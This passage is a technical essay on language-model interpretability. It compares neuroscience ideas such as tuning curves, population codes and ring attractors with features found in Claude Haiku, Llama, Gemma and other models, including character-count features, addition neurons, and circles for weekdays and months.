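They also tried to match features across different autoencoders. The features' directions matched only weakly, and their activations on random text matched only a little better. The match became strong when the researchers restricted the comparison to inputs from one manifold. Different autoencoders captured the same overall layout of a concept but divided it into features differently. This evidence supports the claim that Llama represents years along a curve better than the claim that Llama has a feature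 for years ending in 7.

This would also explain why changing one feature often affects a model only slightly or erratically. If a feature covers only a small part of a curve, increasing its activation pushes the vector off the curve instead of along it.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Haiku's count features seem more stable. Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoders of different sizes and found count features with very similar receptive fields, including the gradual widening at higher counts. They call this way of dividing the count "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line anchors the features. A count can't go below zero, so one feature has to cover the beginning, and its position constrains the next one. A circle has no starting point, which is why the four features in the earlier example can rotate freely. If they are right, quantities with a fixed end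 should have canonical features, but circular ones may not.

The count also looks much less diluted than the concepts in Llama. Ten features closely rebuild the average curve, which is six-dimensional, so there are not many more features than dimensions. But Gurnee and colleagues selected those ten for their smooth tuning curves, and mention that they had seen dozens of features vaguely related to line breaks. Selecting features this way tends to favour tidy ones over redundant ones.

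They also report some feature splitting, where a dictionary uses several specialised features when one general feature might have been enough. For example, three features are active between about 20 and 45 characters, but only one of them responds equally at every line width. "Canonical" therefore applies to the receptive fields over the count, not to the number of features. A larger dictionary could split the count further by line width and so contain more features, without any change in Haiku.

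Dictionaries of different sizes can also agree because they have the same training objective. Given the comparison, the crosscoder's size probably doesn't set the widths of the tuning curves, but the sparsity penalty might. Gorton's double curve feature in InceptionV1, for example, shrank when the penalty was stronger. Bhalla and colleagues varied the type of autoencoder and found less agreement between individual features, but they studied other concepts in another model. A more informative test would be to train several types of autoencoder on Haiku's early layers and compare their tuning curves for the count.

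Michaud and colleagues raise a further concern about large dictionaries. An autoencoder with a fixed number of features can use an extra one to detect something new or to divide a common manifold more finely. Suppose that the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that using n features on a manifold reduces its loss in proportion to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of different concepts that a dictionary of N features discovers grows only as

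N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, only the most common concept was a manifold, and all the others were either present or absent. An autoencoder with 100 million features found just 3 million concepts and used the other 97 million features to tile the manifold.

Gurnee and colleagues reply that dictionaries don't seem to over-divide the character count, because larger dictionaries did not divide it more finely. That is good evidence for this manifold, but a dictionary could still over-divide others.

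Michaud and colleagues leave the general question open, partly because they can only guess at α and β. They measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. One estimate of α, based on how language models improve with size, is 0.07 to 0.34, which would be a problem. Another, based on how quickly feature activation frequencies fall off in autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 model, is 0.5 to 0.7. This second estimate seems to contain a mistake. By the paper's formula, the measured slopes of 0.57 to 0.74 should equal 1 + α, which would make α negative and remove the problem.

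The researchers also looked for fine tiling directly. Features packed closely along a manifold should point in almost the same direction as their neighbours. In the Gemma autoencoders, few features had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. When they examined these features in one autoencoder, all the neighbours were inactive across more than 250 million tokens. This is evidence against extremely fine tiling, but the test can't detect moderate tiling, because neighbouring features on a plain circle reach a similarity of 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them. An autoencoder for layer 3b of InceptionV1, the layer with the curve detectors, had many features with near-identical neighbours, but some of these may be duplicates of the same feature.

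### Evidence that does not depend on a dictionary

Researchers can test whether a model uses a quantity without dividing it into features. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced one character count with another in Haiku, they changed the whole six-dimensional part of the vector, so the result doesn't depend on the crosscoder they trained. Bhalla and colleagues did a similar test in Llama. For temperature, they sorted the prompts into bins, computed the average activation in each bin, and moved the model's activation in small steps from one average to the next while tracking the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". For this and other concepts, the model's output changed smoothly and in the expected order.

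These experiments show that the model uses the manifold, but a smooth curve could produce the same results without any units that have preferred values.

The crosscoder was still useful for finding the count. Gurnee and colleagues say they first tried to understand line breaking with probes and interventions alone and made little progress, because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they had not thought to separate the character count from the line width. A dictionary can help researchers find the right quantity even if its individual features are partly arbitrary.

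Parts that the network's architecture defines, such as attention heads, give better evidence for preferred values because their boundaries do not depend on an autoencoder. Haiku's boundary heads attend most strongly to the line break at different distances from the end of the line, and this tuning belongs to the model itself.

The same is true of neurons in a transformer's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. An MLP computes a list of activations and applies a nonlinear function to each one individually. Rotating the list before applying the function would change the result, so a researcher can't freely choose a different set of directions, as they could in the residual stream.

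In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) dispute many researchers' assumption that these neurons are too hard to interpret individually. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the relevant behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B. A similar number of sparse autoencoder features is needed to do the same.

Their experiment on addition is more relevant to tuning. They gave the chat version of the same model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each sum, they scored every neuron by multiplying its activation by an estimate of how strongly that activation affects the answer. They then used the AUC, where 0.5 means guessing, to measure how well each neuron's scores separated sums with a particular last digit from all the others. For each of the ten digits, at least one neuron separated the sums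 well, with an AUC of at least 0.9, or at most 0.1 if its scores were lower for sums ending in that digit. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 had an AUC of 0.999.

At least some of the overlap between tuning curves that researchers see in features also exists in individual neurons. According to the scores that Arora and colleagues list, one neuron in layer 19 responds to sums ending in 0 or 1, another in that layer to sums ending in 8 or 9, and one in layer 20 to sums ending in 6 or 7. But most of the best neurons in later layers are selective for a single digit.

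A search through thousands of neurons might turn up a good match for almost any pattern, so Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that follow the remainder after dividing the sum by other numbers. They found essentially none, apart from one neuron for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5. Both exceptions make sense in a decimal system, since 2 and 5 divide 10. They also found neurons for the tens digit, but the patterns were noisier, and the researchers suspect that these neurons track the approximate size of the sum.

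The scores combine a neuron's response with its effect, so they are not quite tuning curves. A neuron could be active for every sum but affect the output only for sums ending in 7, and it would still look selective. Plotting the raw activations would show whether the response itself is selective.

The addition neurons are also relevant to the year features because they show that a response that repeats every ten steps can exist in Llama without an autoencoder to create it. An automatically written description of one neuron for sums ending in 7 also mentions years such as 2017, so the model may use the same neuron for addition and years.

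### Mixed selectivity in neurons and features

Bhalla and colleagues say that many of the features they found have "mixed selectivity", which in neuroscience means that a neuron's response depends on more than one variable. The clearest of O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's eight cells is an example, since it fired only when the rat faced in certain directions while an experimenter held it. A tuning curve over direction would have described part of this response but missed the effect of being held.

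Mixed selectivity can be useful to an animal. Suppose the animal should respond only when it receives exactly one of two cues. Cell A fires for one cue and cell B for the other. The sum of their responses is 1 for either cue alone and 2 for both together, so no single threshold on the sum gives the right answer. If we add cell C, which fires only when both cues are present, then A + B − 2C is 1 for exactly one cue and 0 otherwise. Cell C seems harder to label than A or B, but it makes the decision easier for whatever reads the population's activity.

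If such cells are common, the meaning of a single cell's activity depends on what the others are doing. Some neuroscientists have therefore questioned whether single cells are the right unit. Howard Eichenbaum, who studied memory and the hippocampus, asked in the title of a 2018 article whether it was time for the cell assembly, a group of cells that work together, to replace feature detectors as the unit of cognition. Bhalla and colleagues cite this article and think researchers studying language models should likewise treat a whole manifold as the basic unit and interpret features in groups.

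Gurnee and colleagues seem to use "mixed selectivity" more loosely than the standard sense, for features that aren't confined to one stretch of one manifold, though they don't define the term. The standard sense would apply to Haiku's count feature that is active between about 20 and 45 characters and responds mostly when the line is nearly full, because its response depends on both the character count and the line width. They treat this feature as a case of feature splitting.

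Mixed selectivity in a neuron means the brain has combined two variables in one cell. A feature, however, can respond to a combination either because the model computes it or because the dictionary had room for a more specialised feature that reduced its loss. For this count feature, a researcher could check whether any individual neurons or attention heads in the same layers respond to the same combination of count and width. If none do, the mixture more likely comes from the crosscoder.

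## Tuning curves against automatic labels in open models

Only Anthropic can inspect the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers can't check its count features directly. They can look for similar features in open models, whose weights anyone can download. T-Tech did this in February 2026 with GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Other groups had already published sparse autoencoders for some of these models, and many of the features have automatically written labels. Researchers can therefore compare a feature's tuning curve with its label, which describes in ordinary language what activates it.

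### Line breaks in open models

T-Tech took 1,000 web documents that contained no line breaks and wrapped each one into lines of at most 150 characters. Some models have a separate token for a line break, while others merge it with spaces or other characters, so the researchers counted any token containing a line break as a line break. They then recorded how often the model's most likely next token was a line break at the places where a line should end.

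GPT-2 was right 12–20% of the time, depending on model size, compared with 71–78% for Gemma-2. Pythia improved from 36% at 160 million parameters to 64% at 410 million. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 39%, and those with at least 1.7 billion parameters scored 61–68%.

Size alone doesn't explain these results, because the largest GPT-2 model scored 44 points lower than a Pythia model less than a third of its size. T-Tech suggests that the training data matters more, particularly how much formatted text it contains. This is plausible, but the two families also differ in their architecture and tokenizers. The accuracy figures don't count how often a model predicts a line break too early, so a model that predicted one after every word would score 100%.

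The researchers also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the number of characters since the last line break. The table gives the best layer for each model. The typical errors are calculated by assuming that counts are spread evenly from 0 to 149, which is nearly true if every line has about 150 characters.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Typical error in characters | Line breaks predicted |
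|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 16 | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 17 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 20 | not given |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 22 | 36% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 23 | 64% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 31 | 64–75% (whole family) |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 35 | 12–20% (whole family) |

The probe scores are a poor guide to how well a model breaks lines. The count is much easier to read from Pythia-160m than from Gemma-3-4B, but Pythia-160m predicts far fewer line breaks. Even in Gemma-2-9B, the probe's typical error is longer than most words, yet the model gets 78% of its line breaks right, which it could hardly do with such a poor estimate. Either the errors are smaller near the end of the line, where precision matters most, or the model has a better estimate in a form that a weighted sum of its activations doesn't recover.

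In Haiku, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. In the open models, the best layer was never one of the first two. Layer 5 is fairly early in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, but layer 18 is past the middle of Gemma-3-4B.

The single line width may explain part of this difference. If every line has 150 characters, a token that is 62 characters from the last line break is also 88 characters from the limit. A probe trained to predict the distance from the last line break can therefore use the model's estimate of either distance. In Haiku, the features for the remaining space appear later than the count features. If the open models work similarly, the probe would do best at a layer where both estimates are available.

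### Labels and measured curves

T-Tech found individual features by averaging each feature's activation at every position in the line and ranking the features by how much this average varied. Ranking them by their correlation with position would have missed some of the best candidates, because a feature whose activation rises in the first half of the line and falls symmetrically in the second has a correlation of zero. The features found by this method include number 126269 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, which peaks near 62 characters, and number 44341 in layer 11 of Gemma-2-9B, which peaks near 69.

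The automatic labels come from Neuronpedia, a website where researchers can browse the features of open models. Usually, a language model reads passages in which a feature was active, along with the feature's activation at each token, and writes a short description. T-Tech compared these labels with the tuning curves of the position features and concluded that the labels often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in counting. It gave no figure for how often this happened.

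The labels of other features suggest why. Feature 126579, from the same dictionary as Llama's 126269, is labeled "names referenced in the text". Such a label works when the tokens that activate the feature share a meaning or grammatical role. Tokens 62 characters into a line share neither, so a language model searching for what they have in common will find nothing or pick out a coincidence.

The passages also make position hard to notice. Neuronpedia lists 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each as the source of its examples for feature 126579. Each passage has roughly 580 characters, and most web text has line breaks only between paragraphs. To label a position feature correctly, the language model would have to find the last line break, count the characters from there to the active tokens, and notice that the count was similar in other passages.

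People have the same difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues could not easily tell Haiku's many line-break features apart by reading examples. They could see what the features did only after measuring them on text with known line widths.

Some labels are vague simply because a weak model wrote them. Neuronpedia has two labels for one feature in layer 15 of Llama, both produced with the same method. GPT-4o mini described the feature as "phrases indicating intention or explanation", while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 described it as phrases that clarify or correct an earlier statement, typically after "I mean". The labels for a feature in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B differ in kind, with one about explanations and definitions and another about the first word after an unusual spacing character.

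Gurnee and colleagues expect better automatic labels to speed up this kind of research, especially if the language model that writes them can investigate in several steps by itself. Such a model could wrap the same text at several widths and plot the results, as the researchers did.

Labels for position features are hard to check automatically. Researchers often give a label to another language model, have it predict the feature's activation on new text, and correlate the predictions with the real activations. To use the label "most active about 60 characters into a line", that model would have to count characters accurately. If it can't, the label will get a low score even if it is correct.

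### What a tuning curve predicts

A label such as "line breaks" fits almost any response to position. A tuning curve gives a preferred value and a width, and shows a response that rises and falls gradually. If the feature belongs to a population code, other features should cover the rest of the line. Each of these properties can be tested.

The preferred values of the Llama and Gemma features are uncertain because T-Tech used only one line width. Feature 126269 might respond to the number of characters since the last line break, the number left before the limit, or the fraction of the line already filled. Wrapping the same text at 100 characters would distinguish these possibilities, because the peak would be in a different place for each.

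| What the feature responds to | Peak of Llama 126269 on 100-character lines | Peak of Gemma 44341 on 100-character lines |
|---|---|---|
| Characters since the last line break | 62 | 69 |
| Characters left in the line | 12 | 19 |
| Fraction of the line | 41 | 46 |

The width of a feature's tuning curve predicts where the feature affects the model's estimate. If feature 126269 is inactive beyond 100 characters, removing it should not change the estimate there. In Haiku, features with higher preferred counts have wider curves. If language models generally count this way, the curves in Llama and Gemma should also widen as the preferred count increases.

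The gradual rise and fall needs a separate check, because a tuning curve is an average. Suppose a feature's average activation at 50 characters is half its maximum. The feature may be about half active at every token in that position, or fully active at half of them and inactive at the rest. Both would give the same smooth curve, but in the second case the feature switches on abruptly, at a slightly different point in each line. Plotting the individual activations at 50 characters would show which is happening.

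T-Tech tested whether the features form a family. Among the 20 features that varied most with position, the peaks covered almost the whole line in Llama, Gemma-2 and GPT-2, which the researchers take as a sign of a distributed code rather than a single counter. But this test is easy to pass, because 20 peaks placed at random along 150 characters would, on average, leave only about 7 characters uncovered at each end. GPT-2 also passed, although it predicts few line breaks correctly and its tuning curves are less clean.

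In a second test, the researchers projected the average activation vector at each position onto the space spanned by the selected features. In the first five principal components, the resulting curve almost matched the original in Llama and Gemma-2, but there were larger gaps in GPT-2. This shows that the features' directions cover the curve, but the projection can combine those directions in any amounts, including negative ones. Gurnee and colleagues ran a stricter test on Haiku by rebuilding its count curve from the features' actual activations.

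### Ordinary descriptions and new words

None of these predictions requires neuroscience. The description "most active about 60 characters into a line" already gives the preferred value. One more sentence could add that the activation falls off gradually on both sides, how far it extends, and that other features cover the rest of the line. A researcher could run all the tests above from this description. Calling the feature a place cell would mainly add an association with rats and the hippocampus.

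This objection seems mostly right. Number 126269 was hard to understand because its label came from reading examples, and measuring its response at every position helped. Anyone can plot an average against a variable without calling the result a tuning curve. The neuroscience terms are more useful for groups of features, where "population code" replaces several sentences and points to existing methods for decoding a value and estimating its precision. "Place cell" is less useful here because it doesn't specify the quantity, the preferred value or the width.

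Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue instead that researchers need new words. Their premise is that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts, so an existing word encourages researchers to see a human concept where the machine has only a similar one. Their example is a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose activation correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. They would call its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

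Hewitt and colleagues also respond to the objection that existing words are enough. They accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but the description could be long, and people can't easily combine long descriptions. They ask the reader to imagine lacking the word "house" and having to describe one each time. Having the word also lets English speakers form "houseboat" and "courthouse".

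Haiku's character count is a good example of this problem. It normally matches the number of characters since the last line break, so the name "character count" seems accurate. But the "@@" illusion suggests that the quantity in the model may be closer to the distance from the last place where a line seems to begin. A researcher who used a new word for it would have less reason to assume that it always matches the human definition.

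By the same argument, "place cell" is a worse choice than "character count". Its meaning comes from neuroscience, and it leads readers to expect a particular mechanism as well as a particular response.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, however, that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They also think successful words are neither too exact nor too general. A word for number 126269 would probably be too exact, since a different autoencoder might divide the same range differently. A word for the quantity that the whole family tracks would be more useful.

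Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model by training an embedding for each one and leaving the model's weights unchanged. One word controls the length of the model's responses, another makes them more varied, and a third stands for what the model itself treats as a good response. All three describe properties that a user might ask for in a prompt. It is less clear how this method would apply to a quantity such as the character count, which the model uses internally but would rarely need to state.

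### A period of 155 characters

T-Tech also made a measurement that seems to say something about the mechanism. The researchers plotted the average activation vectors on the first two principal components and measured each point's angle around the centre, like the angle of a clock hand. They then fitted a straight line to the angle:

θ(p) = ωp + b

Here p is the position in the line, ω is the change in angle per character, and b is the starting angle. The period, 2π/|ω|, is the number of characters needed for a full turn. It came out at 154.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B, 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B and 177.1 for GPT-2. (The page gives the unit as tokens, but the positions are in characters.)

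T-Tech notes that a period of about 155 matches the length of the lines. This does not establish that these models track position with a representation that rotates once per line, because the researchers used only lines of 150 characters, and PCA can produce this result without any rotation in the model.

As with Haiku's twisting count curve, PCA itself can produce the waves, an effect Shinn described in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). In a commentary on that paper, Dyer and Kording point out that very different datasets can therefore have similar components. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (2024) derives a related result for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every location. For large datasets, the components are approximately Fourier modes, which are sine waves of different frequencies. In a simulation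 in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, neurons whose bell-shaped responses differed only in timing produced a horseshoe when plotted on the first two components.

The same approach gives a prediction for a line of 150 characters. Suppose a model has identical, narrow, bell-shaped tuning curves spaced evenly along the line, and nothing that rotates. Apart from their scale, the first two components are then approximately

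c₁(y) = sin(2πy / 150)

c₂(y) = cos(0.0599y) + 0.217

where y is the distance from the middle of the line, from −75 to 75. If both are scaled to the same variance and plotted against each other, they form a horseshoe that turns through about 290° from one end of the line to the other. A straight line fitted to the angle gives a period of about 150 characters. With wider tuning curves, with a standard deviation of about 12 characters, the period is closer to 158. The values for Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2 all lie between these two.

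The average turn per character also fits a horseshoe better than a clock. A clock hand turning steadily through a full circle every 155 characters would turn 2.3° per character. The horseshoe turns only about 1.9° on average, because it turns quickly in the middle of the line and slowly near the ends. T-Tech reports averages of 1.94° for Llama, 1.90° for Qwen and 1.76° for Gemma-2.

Wave-like components may still reflect real structure. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics data, explains that in an artefact, each component typically has its own frequency and the lower frequencies explain more of the variance. The study argues that the structure in its networks is real, partly because the components also separate even from odd numbers of protons, which smoothness alone would not produce.

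Longer lines would directly test whether the character count really rotates with a period of 155. On lines of 300 characters, a real rotation would go round almost twice. If the period comes from PCA, the points should form a single horseshoe again, with a fitted period of about 300.

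## Ring attractors and the circles for weekdays and months

Interpretability researchers have found circular representations of weekdays and months in several language models. Both sequences repeat, with Monday following Sunday and January following December, so they are better candidates for a circle than position in a line of text. A line has two ends, so a model's representation of position in it can look circular in a plot without being a circle.

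Neuroscientists explain some of the brain's circular representations with ring attractors, and the circles in language models might work in the same way.

### How a ring attractor holds an angle

Picture a set of units around a circle, each with a preferred angle. Every unit excites the units with similar preferences and inhibits those further round. In a common model, the strength of the connection between two units depends on the cosine of the angle between them:

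τ · dr(θ)/dt = −r(θ) + max(0, I + mean[(J₀ + J₁ cos(θ − θ′)) · r(θ′)])

Here r(θ) is the firing rate of the unit that prefers the angle θ, and the mean is taken over all units θ′. The term −r(θ) makes the rate decay, and τ sets how quickly. I is a constant input, the same for every unit, so it doesn't favour any angle. The negative J₀ inhibits all units equally, and the positive J₁ adds excitation between units with similar preferred angles.

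Suppose J₀ = −2, J₁ = 4 and I = 1. Two units then excite each other if their preferred angles are less than 60° apart, and otherwise inhibit each other. The network could in principle have every unit firing at the same rate, but this balance is unstable. If one side becomes slightly more active, it excites itself and suppresses the other side until the activity forms a bump:

r(θ) = 1.57 · max(0, cos(θ − p))

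where p is the angle at the bump's peak. Units within 90° of the peak are active and the rest are silent. We can check this by putting it back into the first equation. The average rate is 0.5, so the general inhibition is −2 × 0.5 = −1, which cancels the constant input. The cosine part of the connections then gives each active unit exactly the input it needs to keep its current rate.

The equation does not determine p, so the bump can rest at any angle. The stable states therefore form a continuous circle, and the network stores an angle as the bump's position.

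To move the bump, we can add a term g · sin(θ − θ′) to the connections, which makes them stronger in one direction around the ring than in the other. The bump then moves around the ring at g / (J₁τ) radians per second. With τ = 0.1 seconds and g = 0.4, this is 1 radian, or about 57°, per second. If g is proportional to how fast an animal is turning, the bump adds up the turns and tracks the animal's heading, which is path integration for an angle.

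### What happens after a push

*Interpretable Nonlinear Dynamic Modeling of Neural Trajectories* reduces the ring attractor to two variables. With the symbols slightly changed, *Interpretable Nonlinear Dynamic Modeling of Neural Trajectories* (2016) gives them as

τ₁ · dR/dt = R₀ − R

τ₂ · dφ/dt = v(t)

R is the distance of the network's state from the centre of the ring, φ is its angle, and v(t) is the turning signal. Suppose the ring has a radius of 1 and something pushes the state out to R = 1.5. After 3τ₁, R is back to about 1.025. But if something pushes φ from 40° to 70° and there is no turning signal, φ stays at 70°.

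This gives four tests for a ring attractor:

- The bump persists when no input favours any angle.
- The state returns to the ring after a push off it.
- The state stays where a push along the ring leaves it.
- The bump moves at a rate set by a velocity signal.

The two pushes are most informative together because they separate a ring attractor from two simpler systems.

| System | After a push off the ring | After a push along the ring |
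|---|---|---|
| A store that keeps whatever it holds | The change remains | The change remains |
| Ring attractor | The change fades | The change remains |
| A single stable state | The change fades | The change fades |

Real networks pass the third test only approximately. Noise along the ring accumulates because nothing corrects it, so the stored angle drifts. Small irregularities in the connections can also break the continuous circle into separate resting points. Similarly, a general model fitted to 150 simulated trajectories of the two-variable system had separate fixed points around the ring, most of them stable, instead of a continuous circle.

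He and colleagues provide software that searches recordings of neurons for loops, which they treat as signatures of ring attractors. A loop is good evidence that the neurons represent something circular. An experimenter needs to disturb the representation or remove its input to find out what maintains it.

### The fruit fly's compass

Some of the clearest evidence for a ring attractor in a brain comes from the fruit fly. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman imaged neurons in head-fixed flies as they walked on a ball in a virtual-reality arena. The neurons' branches tile the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped structure in the centre of the brain, so here the units physically form a circle.

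Seelig and Jayaraman found a bump of activity that moved around the ring as the fly turned relative to visual landmarks. In darkness, the bump still followed the fly's turns. It persisted when the fly had neither visual cues nor movement to go by. These results cover the first and fourth tests. Seelig and Jayaraman described them as suggestive of a ring attractor. They are not conclusive, because a bump can also follow a signal that another part of the brain maintains.

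In 2017, Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues intervened directly on the bump in flying flies with fixed heads. They used light to activate neurons at a chosen place on the ring. A new bump formed there and replaced the original one, and the circuit kept it there after the light went off, as the third test requires.

The experiment is also relevant to the second test, because a state with two bumps is not on the ring, and the network returned to one bump. Kim and colleagues concluded that the circuit combines local excitation with inhibition across the whole ring, much like the cosine model.

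### Finding the circles in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues describe circles that represent concepts, and they believe these were the first that a language model was shown to use. They were looking for features that need more than one dimension. A point on a circle qualifies because its two coordinates constrain each other, and no rotation of the axes makes them independent. Latitude and longitude, if they vary independently, are just two one-dimensional features.

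"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for multidimensional features by grouping the features of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions and examining what each group represented together. The groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century were among the 28 of GPT-2's 1,000 groups that scored highest on the paper's measures. In each of these three groups, the points lay in order around a circle. The paper also found circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B.

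Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. The prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covered every combination of starting point and offset up to one full cycle.

| Model | Correct on weekdays (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

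GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can do arithmetic with it.

For the two larger models, the researchers trained a probe to read the starting day or month as a point on a circle. They numbered the weekdays and gave day a the coordinates

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

They then replaced the model's point with that of another day and set the rest of the vector at that token to its average over all the prompts, which removes any other information about the original day that the model might use instead. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector did.

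They also tried points that were not on the circle. In layer 5 of Mistral, the answer followed the angle of the point, which suggests that the angle encodes the day.

These experiments are good evidence that later layers read the starting day or month from the circle. But they all changed the starting point, so they don't show whether the model also does the addition on the circle. It could read "August" from the circle, convert it into another form, and do the addition there.

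### Adding months in base 10

Llama 3.1 8B seems to calculate months by ordinary addition, according to Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. They had good reason to expect a rotation instead, because small transformers trained only on modular addition do use circular representations to compute it.

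Feucht and colleagues studied questions about months, weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums such as "6 + 8 =". For each task, they searched for a small subspace that holds one quantity, such as the starting month. If they have found the right subspace for the starting month, copying only its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December.

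Just before the MLP in layer 18, such subspaces at the last token of the prompt contained both the starting month and the offset. Just after this MLP, copying the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while copying the answer began to work. The layer had apparently combined the two inputs. The starting month's own token had a circle throughout, but a probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

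The researchers then copied the result from one task to another. For example, copying it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Such transfers worked at least 40% of the time for each of the three cyclic tasks, and for months they were about as accurate as the model's normal answers.

In the reverse experiment, researchers copied activations from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, and the model tended to write 14 (8 + 6) rather than 2. Across prompts about months, it gave the predicted sum over 60% of the time, counting answers that were too high by 100, such as 114. Rotation around a circle of months can't explain this, because 2 and 14 are the same point on that circle.

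| Period of the circle | Angle for 2 | Angle for 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (months) | 60° | 60° |
| 2 | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 288° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° |
| 20 | 36° | 252° |

The model uses circles for the sum, but their periods suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each circle represents the number's remainder after division by that circle's period, and several circles together identify the number.

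The researchers could also see the sum in some questions that the model answered incorrectly. For example, copying from "twenty months after October" into an ordinary sum could produce 30, the correct total before conversion to a month. In these cases, the model seems to have added correctly but failed at the conversion. The researchers have not worked out how it does the conversion.

To test the circles more directly, the researchers trained probes on ordinary sums and used them to change the angles in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The model's answers changed to match the new sums, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. They think this may mean that these features alone can't fully override the rest of the computation. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work,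 calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

The copying experiments don't have this problem because they used activations the model had produced itself. The evidence that Llama computes 14 is therefore stronger than the evidence that these circles are enough to control its answer.

### A population vector in the weights

The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. When Feucht and colleagues kept these 28 and set all the others in that MLP to zero, accuracy was still 86%.

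The neurons form groups that respond periodically to the sum. For instance, a neuron in the group with period 10 responds similarly to sums of 4, 14 and 24. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' finding that the chat version of the same model has neurons for particular last digits.

Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. For neurons in the same group, these vectors lie mostly in one plane, so we can draw them as arrows. For the question "four hours after 18:00", the arrows for period 5 add up to an arrow that points close to 144°, the angle for 22.

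The sum of the arrows is a population vector. Unlike with the curve detectors in InceptionV1, it is part of the network's own computation.

The groups with short periods make the result more precise. Two of the neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the correct one.

None of this involves a ring attractor, because the neurons in the MLP don't excite or inhibit each other and each responds once per token. The model computes the angle in a single step and doesn't need to hold it steady against disturbances.

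Feucht and colleagues' results are consistent with the earlier interventions, which changed the starting day or month at its own token. But the results undermine the natural interpretation of those interventions, that the model turns the weekday circle to find the answer. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, Llama, and only questions that count forwards. Mistral 7B could use another method, and Llama might handle "four months before July" differently.

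### How word statistics produce circles

If Llama doesn't add by rotating its circle of months, the reason it has the circle is less obvious. The circle probably comes from the model's training text. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out that "Monday" appears with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with other days.

In *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada and colleagues derived the circles from a symmetry in such statistics. Under this symmetry, how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so January and March, for example, occur together as often as June and August.

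A small calculation shows why this leads to a circle. Suppose a model gives two weekdays vectors whose similarity matches how strongly the words are associated in text, and that the similarity c(d) depends only on the number of days d between them. The directions along which the seven vectors vary are then sine and cosine waves around the week. The variation along a wave that completes k cycles per week is proportional to

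λₖ = Σ c(d) · cos(2πkd / 7)

where the sum runs over all seven days. Let the similarity be 1 for the same day, 0.5 for neighbouring days, 0.2 for days two apart, and 0.1 for days three apart. Once we subtract the average of the seven vectors, the sine and cosine that go round once per week account for about 62% of the remaining variation. Those that go round twice account for 25%, and those that go round three times for 14%. In a plot of the two strongest directions, the weekdays lie in order on a circle.

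This calculation uses no recurrent connections and no arithmetic. Any model that learns which words occur together should form something like this circle, including GPT-2, which can't answer the questions. So the circle by itself is weak evidence about how the model computes with weekdays.

### The gaps between the weekdays

A ring attractor has a stable state at every angle, while the weekday circle has only seven points. It is unclear whether the positions between those points represent anything in the model.

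Engels and colleagues saw some evidence that positions between weekdays on the circle represent intermediate times. In Mistral 7B, the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the representation of Monday slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Goodfire found that moving Llama's activations along the circle shifted the model's answer smoothly from one day to the next. Moving them in a straight line between two days produced words that weren't weekdays.

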